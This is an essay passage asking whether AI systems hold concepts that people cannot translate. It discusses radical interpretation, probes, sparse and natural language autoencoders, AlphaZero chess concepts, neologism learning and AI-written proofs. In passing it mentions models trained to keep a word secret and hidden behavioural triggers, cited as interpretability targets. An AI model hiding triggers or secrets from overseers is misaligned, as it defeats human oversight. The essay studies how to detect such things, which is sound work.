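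Richardson's proposal fits the AI cases well, because it concerns what a person would need to think with a machine's concept, not just to have a word for it. This distinction matters for some of the uses Cappelen and Dever have in mind. They mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. We cannot give a system this rule, as we understand it, if it has no concept of injury. They suggest looking for one of the system's own concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a similar role. But such a concept could agree with ours in every case we tested and differ in a new one, and with this rule a single difference could be serious.

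Cappelen and Dever also discuss European data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. If a bank told Lucie that it had refused her a loan because she was gloobish, that might be true, but she would learn nothing she could check or change. If the bank gave her the nearest English equivalent, such as "unstable income", she would have something to dispute, but it might not be the reason for the decision.

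## Does seeing inside an AI system settle what its states mean?

Suppose Lucie's bank asks some researchers to find out what its loan program means by "gloobish". You had to work out what "gavo" meant from what the fisherman said and did, because Davidson allows an interpreter only behaviour as evidence. The researchers can read every number inside the program, rerun it from the same state as often as they like, and change one number to see what happens. If we have trouble finding out what people mean only because we can't look inside their heads, it should be much easier to find out what a machine means.

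### Everything about Karl except what he means

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would happen to him under other conditions, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. We have to work that out from the physics, which Lewis did not think anyone could really do. He wanted to know how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine the facts about Karl's mind.

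Even with all this information, Lewis's interpreter still needs the principle of charity. The physical facts about Karl don't include which of his states are beliefs, so Lewis needs rules to connect the physics with the mind. On his version of charity, Karl should believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training. Another rule is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis thinks these rules are common-sense platitudes that help define the words "belief" and "desire", so a creature that did not roughly fit them would not have beliefs or desires.

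Lewis thinks that if the physical facts and the rules allow two interpretations of Karl, there is nothing more to find out about which is correct. Quine held a similar view about rival translations of "gavagai", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. He thought that no physical fact settles which translation is correct, whereas the physical facts about a gas do settle its temperature. A brain scan might not help, because its results might also fit both translations.

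### A log of a machine's beliefs and goals

Lewis's imaginary task is more realistic when Karl is a computer program. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts Davidson's behavioural method with Lewis's physical one. He also describes a third method for AI systems that starts from facts about the computation, such as the network's structure, internal activity, inputs and outputs.

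Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that records an AI system's attitudes as it works. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment that moving the queen to f8 will probably win, and then the goal of making that move. He calls the project *propositional* interpretability because beliefs and goals are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system whose goal is to kill humans and in one whose goal is to avoid killing them. It also matters whether a system that represents a war expects the war or wants it.

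Some philosophers deny that AI systems have beliefs or desires, so Chalmers allows for simpler versions of these states that do not require a mind. Even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have a goal of 70. These simpler states give an interpreter a starting point, which Cappelen and Dever thought AI systems might lack. But a thermostat's goal is much simpler than the detailed beliefs and intentions that Davidson thought speech requires.

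The log also has to be in some language. Lewis specified Karl's beliefs with sentences of our language or of Karl's. Chalmers points out that we might have to translate a log in the system's own language before we could use it. He also thinks we should be open to propositions that neither language can express, and suggests that new notation might capture them imperfectly. This leaves open a possibility that Davidson rejected. However, the notation would help only people who could learn what it meant.

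The numbers inside a system may not settle what its states mean. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the lakes and rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes just like water. He argued that the people there would not mean water by "water", even if they were exactly like us inside. If he was right, researchers also need to know what the system's states are connected to in the world. Chalmers thinks they could add such facts where they have them, and otherwise use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

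### How does a direction get an English name?

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. If each list had only two numbers, we could plot it as a point on paper, draw an arrow in any direction, and measure how far the point lies along the arrow. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A direction is a set of fixed weights, one for each number, and we find how far a list lies along it by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results.

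A probe finds the direction for a concept that the researcher has already chosen, such as *cat*:

1. Collect many texts and sort them into those about cats and those about other things.
2. Run the model on each text and record its activations.
3. Have a computer find weights that give a high total for the cat texts and a low total for the others.
4. Test the weights on new texts.

If the weights work on the new texts, the activations carry information about cats. The researcher supplied the English label at the start by using it to sort the texts.

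With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to choose the concepts first. It is a small additional network, and it works like this:

1. Take a list of activations from the model, with perhaps 10,000 numbers.
2. Convert it into a much longer list, in which nearly every number has to be zero.
3. Try to rebuild the original list from the few numbers that are not zero.
4. Adjust the network and repeat until the rebuilt lists are close to the originals.

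Each place in the longer list is called a unit and corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method on a version of its language model, Claude. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

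Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards a sparse autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately, whether or not anyone can understand its units. A person or another language model labels each unit after training, by looking at the inputs that make the unit most active and writing down what they have in common.

This labelling is translation into our vocabulary. As you did with "gavo", the labeller looks for English words that fit the occasions, in this case the texts where a unit is active, and has to decide which exceptions to ignore. Chalmers notes that other bridges can activate the Golden Gate unit. Someone who labels it "Golden Gate Bridge" treats these cases as noise, much as we might have treated the wet tile that the speaker called a zorb. If no English phrase fits a unit well, it gets a poor label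 or none. Just under half of the units in the 2024 study seemed interpretable, and Claude interpreted them.

### Texas or big southern cities?

Two labels can fit all the evidence so far and still differ on new inputs. In an example from Šekrst and Geld, a state is active when a text mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas or for large cities in the southern United States. We can extend the example to some other places:

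| Place in the text | Active if the state means "Texas"? | Active if it means "large southern US city"? |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, Houston or El Paso | yes | yes |
| Tokyo or Paris | no | no |
| Marfa, a small town in Texas | yes | no |
| Atlanta | no | yes |

A researcher who had tried only the places in the first two rows could choose either label. Testing Marfa and Atlanta would help the researcher decide, unless the state was strongly active for Dallas, weakly for Marfa and very weakly for Atlanta. In that case neither label would be quite right, and the researcher would have to choose between a simple label that nearly fits and a clumsy one that fits better.

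Researchers can also change the state and see what the model does. In 2025 a team at Anthropic asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that a feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". We would expect this if the first feature stood for Texas, but would have no reason to expect it if the feature stood for "large southern US city".

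Šekrst and Geld mention as a limitation that the features in this experiment belonged to a more readable model trained to imitate Claude. But the researchers made the change in Claude itself, and a badly wrong account of how Claude worked would probably have predicted the wrong answer.

The experiment tests the label differently from the table, which covers only what makes the state active. Many philosophers think a state's meaning depends both on what it carries information about and on how the system uses it. Chalmers says that probes mostly show what information a state carries, while interventions mostly show how the system uses it. His example is a network trained to play the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white tile. When researchers changed the activations for one square from "black" to "white", the network made moves that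 suited a white tile.

### When a machine says "wolf"

An AI system can also use one of our words for a different concept. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) cite an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background. Anyone who tested it only on wolves in snow and dogs on grass would have thought it had learned our concept of a wolf.

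Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. They compare the problem with dividing juice between a tall, thin glass and a short, wide one. A young child may think the tall glass holds more even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so a child and an adult who both want to be fair could disagree about how to divide the juice. Similarly, an AI system told to "protect wolves" might try to do so by protecting snow.

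The wolf example shows that shared words do not guarantee shared concepts, but the concept involved was not alien. The experimenters had picked training pictures to produce the mistake. Once people could see which parts of a picture affected the answer, they could use the English word "snow" to describe what the classifier had learned.

### Training models to describe activations

Researchers have recently trained language models to do the labelling. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learn to answer questions such as which inputs activate a certain direction. If the inputs are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), a model is trained to report how active one of its own neurons is at a particular word. We could not tell from that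 number what the neuron's activity meant, even if the number were perfectly accurate.

Some studies find that a model explains its own internal states better than other models can explain them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. A model already works in the same internal format as the states it is explaining, while a different model has to learn the format first.

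*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the most ambitious method so far. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Reconstructions for three versions of Claude scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 is a perfect match.

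The descriptions have helped researchers find the cause of a model's error. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had begun to treat the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

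Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by translating them into French. This lowered the score only slightly, so the two copies were probably not relying on a secret code in the English wording. The researchers also edited some descriptions and used the edits to alter the model's activity. When Claude had to complete a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. After they changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, the model ended its own line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the model had a clue that even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers.

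The descriptions also contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the text's general theme were accurate, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend looking for repeated themes and testing them by other methods.

A high rebuilding score does not show that a description is true. Before the main training, the describing model learns from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model reading the text would be thinking about. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test in which Claude instead wrote deliberately false summaries for a small model. The resulting system scored 0.68, although fewer than 1% of its claims were true of the text. A system that started from normal summaries scored 0.70, and only 7.6% of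 its claims were true.

These two systems look like Quine's rival translation manuals, because they fit the activations almost equally well but give conflicting descriptions. There may still be a fact about which is better. A description that mentions a book is plainly wrong if the text is about exercise machines. The score was a poor test of truth, perhaps because both systems usually quoted the last word of the text correctly and this was enough to rebuild much of the activation. Šekrst and Geld compare such descriptions to a witness who helps the police pick out a suspect but may be wrong about what the suspect did.

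### What is in the part we can't explain?

A score between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The score measures distances between lists of numbers and doesn't count concepts, so this doesn't mean that a fifth or more of the model's concepts are alien. The description also has to be shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it may leave out things that are easy to understand, just as a 500-word summary of a telephone directory would leave out almost everything in it.

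Better tools have recovered some of what earlier ones missed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested models that had learned to keep a word secret. For six words, including "moon" and "ship", the descriptions revealed the secret more often when they came from an earlier stage of processing than the one the describing system had trained on. The missing information was an ordinary English word, and the researchers had been examining the wrong stage. A version of the describing system that used many stages at once roughly matched or outperformed the original on most tests.

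Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why useful information might not appear in a description:

- The activations may not contain it.
- It may be there but do little to help rebuild the activation, so training does not reward the system for mentioning it.
- It may help, but the system has not yet learned to report it.

None of these requires an alien concept, but their tests could not have found one. The correct answers are things like a secret word, a writer's native language or the period when a book was written, and researchers can mark them only because they already have words for them. Progress on such tests therefore shows that earlier tools were weak, but not that everything the tools still miss is familiar.

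Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model may be unable to state the hidden trigger for some behaviour, even though other methods can detect it. But this would not make the trigger alien, because if someone had planted it, they could tell us what it was.

Better evidence of an alien concept would be a direction in a model's internal activity that we can identify and whose effects we can predict, but that nobody can describe well even as the tools improve. For most of the unexplained activity, we haven't identified any such directions. We don't know whether it contains one distinction or a thousand, or whether the model uses it for anything.

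### Do researchers find human concepts because they look for them?

Quine's remark that we are bound to "adapt any alien pattern to our own" is a reason to worry about all these methods. A probe starts with a human category, and someone labels a sparse autoencoder's units in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start their system with English summaries, then penalise it for straying too far from that style. In some early experiments without the English start, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score rose. The garbled text may have been a code for ordinary things, but it shows that the descriptions are readable partly because researchers made them so.

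The best reply is that interventions can prove a label wrong. The researchers' bias toward the word "Texas" might have led them to choose a bad label, but it could not have made the model answer "Sacramento". If a label correctly predicts the effects of many new interventions, the model is probably using something close to our concept, though it could still differ from ours in untested cases.

This is a good reply for labels that researchers have tested, but it doesn't address the units that have no label. A tourist who speaks only English might come home from Japan and report that the Japanese speak excellent English. Her conversations would be evidence about the people she talked to, but not about the people she couldn't talk to. Experiments with Texas, rabbits and the Golden Gate Bridge have a similar bias, because researchers can design a clear test only after they have some idea of what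 a state means.

### What is left of Davidson's argument?

Davidson's main argument against untranslatable languages depends on the claim that we understand truth only through translation, not on our inability to see inside people's heads. A complete record of a model's activations neither supports nor refutes that claim, so having one leaves the argument about as strong or weak as it was.

His claim about beliefs and concepts is more vulnerable. Davidson said no evidence could force us to decide whether someone has different concepts from ours or just different beliefs. Suppose a machine calls round things "zorbs" and also calls a wet square tile a "zorb". In other tests, we found an internal state that is active for round things and makes the machine expect them to roll. If the wet tile activates that state, the machine has probably mistaken the tile for something round. If the tile doesn't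 activate it, but another state responds to both round things and wet squares and produces the word "zorb", the machine probably has a different concept from ours, which covers both.

Davidson could reply that we identified the first state only by assuming that the machine is usually right about what is round and what will roll. That is true, and Lewis's interpreter would have to make similar assumptions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports some evidence, from tests with word analogies, that activations have the kind of structure Davidson and Lewis wanted from an interpretation, in which the meaning of a whole depends on its parts.

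So we still need some agreement with a machine before we can interpret it, but with that agreement, looking inside can tell us things that its words and actions leave open. Researchers who had thoroughly tested a few hundred labels could also look for a state that affects the machine's decisions but fits none of those labels.

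## Have researchers found machine concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

Chess is a good place to look for such a state because people have written down centuries of chess knowledge and computers now play far better than any human. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, still found many strong correspondences between its internal states and human chess concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked. The journal version appeared in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

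### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves, with a search that explores what might follow. The search produces one line of play that AlphaZero prefers and many that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that the idea behind a preferred line would show up as a direction in the network's activations, and they looked for it like this:

1. Choose a position where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. The difference may depend on something that the program learned late in training.
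2. Record the activations, *z*, at each step of the preferred line and of several worse lines.
3. Find a set of weights, *v*, that gives the preferred line a higher total than the worse lines at every step, so that *v·z*(preferred) > *v·z*(worse). If the point of the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality goes the other way.
4. Among the weights that satisfy this, choose those with the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most of them zero.

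The researchers then looked for other positions where the same weights separate good lines from bad ones. They called these positions prototypes of the concept.

A test of whether each concept could be taught removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. The researchers trained it on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. For the concepts that passed, this training improved its results much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did.

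To test for novelty, the researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its direction more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

The novelty test measures how people play, which can differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand a type of sacrifice well and never risk it in a tournament. The teaching test removed candidates for several reasons. Some were probably useless, but the test would also have removed any concept that was too hard to learn from examples.

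### Four champions take lessons

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first tried a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

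| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to chase it away. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, which makes up for the bishop's apparently wasted move. White can now give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved.

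Most of Schut and colleagues' examples seem to be new combinations of known ideas, which they count as superhuman knowledge. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmasters described AlphaZero's ideas as "very interesting" and "something new", and one called part of a plan "not natural".

The scores are encouraging but far from conclusive. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept, which Schut and colleagues report as statistically significant. A cruder check gives weaker evidence: if the lessons made no difference and each of the ten scores that changed was as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight would still rise in about one of every 18 experiments.

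After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, although they point out that champions look for unusual moves anyway. They compared their machine student's lessons with training on random positions, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters. It would have helped to test a few grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

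Even if the grandmasters learned from the puzzles, we can't be sure that they learned AlphaZero's concept. They might have learned a similar concept that picks the same moves in these positions, just as someone might think "zorb" means "round" because most zorbs are round. Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what two of their puzzles for the same concept have in common. If a player reliably found the right moves in hundreds of such positions, we would have good reason to think they had the concept, even if they couldn't define it. People already learn a lot of chess from examples in this way.

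### Does understanding AI require new words?

Schut and colleagues draw what people know (H) and what machines know (M) as two overlapping circles. Their chess concepts are supposed to come from the part of M outside H, which contains what only machines know. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses the same diagram to argue that we should invent words for machine concepts and for human concepts that we want machines to learn.

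Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts people and machines seem to share differ slightly on close inspection. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", to remind us that it may differ from ours. This seems sensible, because a familiar label like "Texas" makes a researcher less likely to ask whether the machine's concept includes Marfa, a town in Texas.

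A good new word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is too general to tell us much. Hewitt and colleagues think that a complete record of a network's activity is likewise too specific, and that general remarks about its behaviour are too general.

Their paper's title claims more than their argument supports. They concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any machine concept, if the description can be long and cumbersome. But they argue that we could hardly talk about houses if we had to describe one each time we mentioned it. That is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that some machine concepts have no short name in our language. They also want new words for concepts just beyond what we now understand, which people can learn with help. If there are machine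 concepts that no human could learn, naming them would let us do little more than refer to them.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add such words to a language model. A model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method changes one embedding and nothing else:

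1. Add a new word to the vocabulary, and give it the embedding of an unrelated ordinary word to start with.
2. Collect questions, and after each one write "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. Pair each question with an answer that has the property you want, such as being one sentence long.
4. Adjust the new word's embedding until the model tends to give answers like these.

The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word. The researchers used Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, and trained each word on 2,100 examples.

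The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. It had seen the word only in requests, never in a definition, but it could often give a fair description. For a word that produced wrong answers, it described incomplete and incoherent replies, "like a digital shrug". A model can make up a plausible definition, so the researchers tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

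In the table below, 0% means the answers were like the model's usual ones, and 100% means they had as much of the property as the training examples. Scores can go above 100%. The long descriptions are another model's summaries of Gemma's replies to a twelve-question questionnaire.

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
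| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Very long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average for all seven properties | 92% | 83% | 39% |

An English description therefore did nearly as well as the new word on average. This is good evidence that the model could report something about how it used the word, but weak evidence that English lacks the concepts, since the researchers had chosen properties that English already describes. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model, Mistral 7B, and compared the new words with plain English instructions. The two did equally well for answers of under 50 words, but for answers that suit young children, the instructions reached 86% on the same scale and the new word 69%.

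Mistral also produced words of its own. When Park and colleagues asked it about the new word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes used "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. They suspect that this was a failed attempt at the new word, which the model had rarely seen in an answer, so "Poornessily" may not express an unfamiliar concept.

Hewitt and colleagues used a second model to define a better candidate for a machine concept. They trained a new word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model from Google, would be more likely to give than a reference answer. With the word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when it saw five examples. We can define the property in a sentence, but most of us wouldn't know how to recognise it. The definition relies on Gemini, just as "gloobish" relied on a machine's red light.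 Nobody seems to have tested whether people could learn to pick out these answers with practice.

### Why does "lack" mean "short"?

Hewitt and colleagues also found what they call machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, they trained a new word to make Gemma answer in one sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer" without using the trained word, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu named three ingredients and told the cook to repeat. Gemini-2.5-Flash had never been trained on the new word, but asking it for "a lack answer" also cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

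English speakers don't normally use "lack" this way, and it is a real discovery that two models respond to it alike. But the word just means brevity here, a concept people already have. A person who heard "Give me a lack answer" might even guess that it meant an answer with something missing. Anyone who has read the last paragraph knows how to use the word with these models. Google made both, so we don't know whether other companies' models respond to it the same way.

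Some of the other synonyms may partly reflect the words whose embeddings were used as starting points. The word for short answers began with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for flattering answers began with the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "unrivaled". Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did make the replies more flattering, but only by a quarter of the full amount.

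### Patterns in pictures that people cannot see

In all these cases, people can see the chess move or read the answer, but image classifiers sometimes rely on patterns that people do not notice at all. A classifier that correctly recognised a dog in a photograph may label it a cat after small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels, even though the photograph looks the same to us. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. For years, many researchers considered these mistakes simple malfunctions.

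In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the tiny changes can carry useful information. They took pictures from ten categories and gave each picture a new label at random. They then altered each picture slightly until a classifier gave it the new label. To a person, the altered pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a second classifier on these pictures and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It was right about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the altered pixels that also helps to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary pictures.

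The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether these patterns are features of the world or artefacts of how such networks process images. Lens flare, for example, is an artefact of the camera. The bright rings in a photograph taken towards the sun follow regular laws, and you could use them to work out where the sun was, but there were no rings in the sky. Classifiers may be detecting real features of cats that we have missed, or the patterns may be more like lens flare, in which case studying them would teach us mostly about the classifier.

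Later evidence somewhat favours the view that the patterns are artefacts. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learned about images in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts, whereas a real feature of cats should help most systems that learn about cats. In the same year, another group reported that people can perceive the changes to some extent. When people had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, they chose the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

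Neither result settles the question for every pattern, and adversarial examples persist. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues note that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a language model's reply. They cite this as a reason to doubt that human and machine concepts will converge as models improve.

### Can anyone understand the new proofs?

AI systems began to prove famous mathematical conjectures in large numbers in 2026, so we can now ask whether mathematicians can follow ideas that no human thought of. On 6 October OpenAI released proofs of hundreds of results, including the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if you settle for a poor approximation. For example, suppose thousands of guests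 at a party must each choose a coloured hat. For many pairs of guests, a rule matches each colour one of them might wear with exactly one colour for the other. If there are enough colours, it can be extremely hard even to tell whether some choice of hats would satisfy nearly all the rules or every choice would break nearly all of them.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages she sent him on the night of the release. She wrote that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code" and called it "some alien craziness". (A code here is a redundant way of writing something down, so that a reader can detect errors by looking at only a few symbols.) She also complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help.

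These comments were a first reaction to a difficult paper, so they are better evidence of how the proof felt than of whether people can learn it. Even then, Moshkovitz could say that the code was recursive and how it differed from two codes specialists know. She also thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens". Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, has since named the new device the "latent alphabet gadget". It combines a decoding rule with a kind of random noise that rarely affects an honest decoder but that certain families of linear functions can detect. AI systems did the reading for Xie's survey, so it does not show that any person has grasped the proof, but its description of the gadget is in ordinary technical English.

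Xie's survey covers 38 groups of results from the release. Xie classes several devices as new but often finds established methods in new settings, and identifies no new theory on the scale of the great theories of modern mathematics. Another result from the release, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, fits this pattern. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had expected a proof of this weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis to need new concepts, but within two weeks they understood the proof well enough to see that it relied on hidden connections between old ones.

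AI systems may still combine familiar ideas in their own way. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and AI and human proofs were more likely to differ on propositions with more complex proofs. However, any student of geometry can follow the AI proofs, even where they cite different results from the human ones.

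People have already made some AI proofs much easier to understand. The Komlós conjecture concerns sums of arrows of length at most one, in any number of dimensions. It says that by choosing which arrows to reverse before adding them, you can always keep every coordinate of the total below a fixed limit, however many arrows there are. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts that an AI research agent found the first proof, which used a lot of advanced theory. Mathematicians then found that they could do without much of that theory, and Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes a similar case from the spring, in which two people rewrote an AI solution to a problem of Paul Erdős in readable form. A month later, a larger group published a paper expanding the solution's key idea.

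The proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be much harder to digest. The hypothesis implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to obtain a proof that runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it unreadable.

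Checking a proof is different from understanding it. Lean confirms that each line follows from earlier ones, which is enough to show that the theorem is true. To understand the proof, a mathematician must be able to say why it works, which steps matter, and what would go wrong if the assumptions changed. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

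A proof in Lean cannot contain a concept that no human language can express, because every term in it has a definition that leads back to basic notions that people built into the system. People may still be unable to follow the proof if its definitions are too long or it has too many steps. But a model might use other concepts to find the proof. It has to favour some approaches over others as it searches, as AlphaZero favours some lines of play, and whatever it uses to choose between them need not appear in the finished proof. To find out whether it does use other concepts, researchers would have to look inside the model, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

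### What kind of untranslatable?

We can sort these cases by the four claims about untranslatable concepts: that a concept has no name yet, that it can be learned but not expressed briefly, that people cannot learn it, and that people could not recognise it as thought.

| Case | Closest claim | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Hard to put into words but learnable | Four players, few puzzles and no comparison group |
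| "Lack" as a request for brevity | None, since the concept is familiar | Some machine-only synonyms may be harder to explain |
| Answers that Gemini would probably give | No ordinary name, though easy to define | Nobody has tested whether people can learn to recognise them |
| Patterns in adversarial examples | Possibly beyond human learning | They may be artefacts, and people may be slightly sensitive to them |
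| The code in the Unique Games proof | New but learnable | Specialists have only begun to study it |
| The proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Too long to grasp in its present form | Someone may find a shorter version |

Adversarial patterns come closest to the third claim, but people can learn about things they cannot see, such as radio waves. If researchers could describe the patterns mathematically or build an instrument that displayed them, people might learn to recognise them. But the patterns might also depend on thousands of small measurements that no simpler rule summarises, like the deep-sea animals' distinction between currents. In that case the instrument, like the sailor's lamp, would show us which pictures belong together but not why.

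None of the cases supports the fourth claim, and it is hard to see how any experiment could. Researchers notice a machine concept because it affects which moves a program plays or which answers it gives, so they would never notice a form of thought that had no observable effect.

The five chess concepts on which the grandmasters did not improve may be the best candidates for concepts that people cannot learn. An earlier version of AlphaZero learned all five from examples, so they can at least be taught to a machine. The grandmasters' lack of progress could easily be due to chance, since there were only about four puzzles per concept before the lesson and four after it. But if champions studied one of these concepts for a year, with unlimited examples and the chance to play against the program, and still did not improve, that would be some evidence of a useful concept that people cannot learn.

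## Do separately trained AI systems arrive at the same concepts?

Rescher expected inquirers with different senses and interests to form different concepts, even in the same world. We can't test this on aliens, but we can compare AI systems that differ in design, training data and kind of input. If they draw the same distinctions anyway, that would be some evidence that the world itself favours those distinctions.

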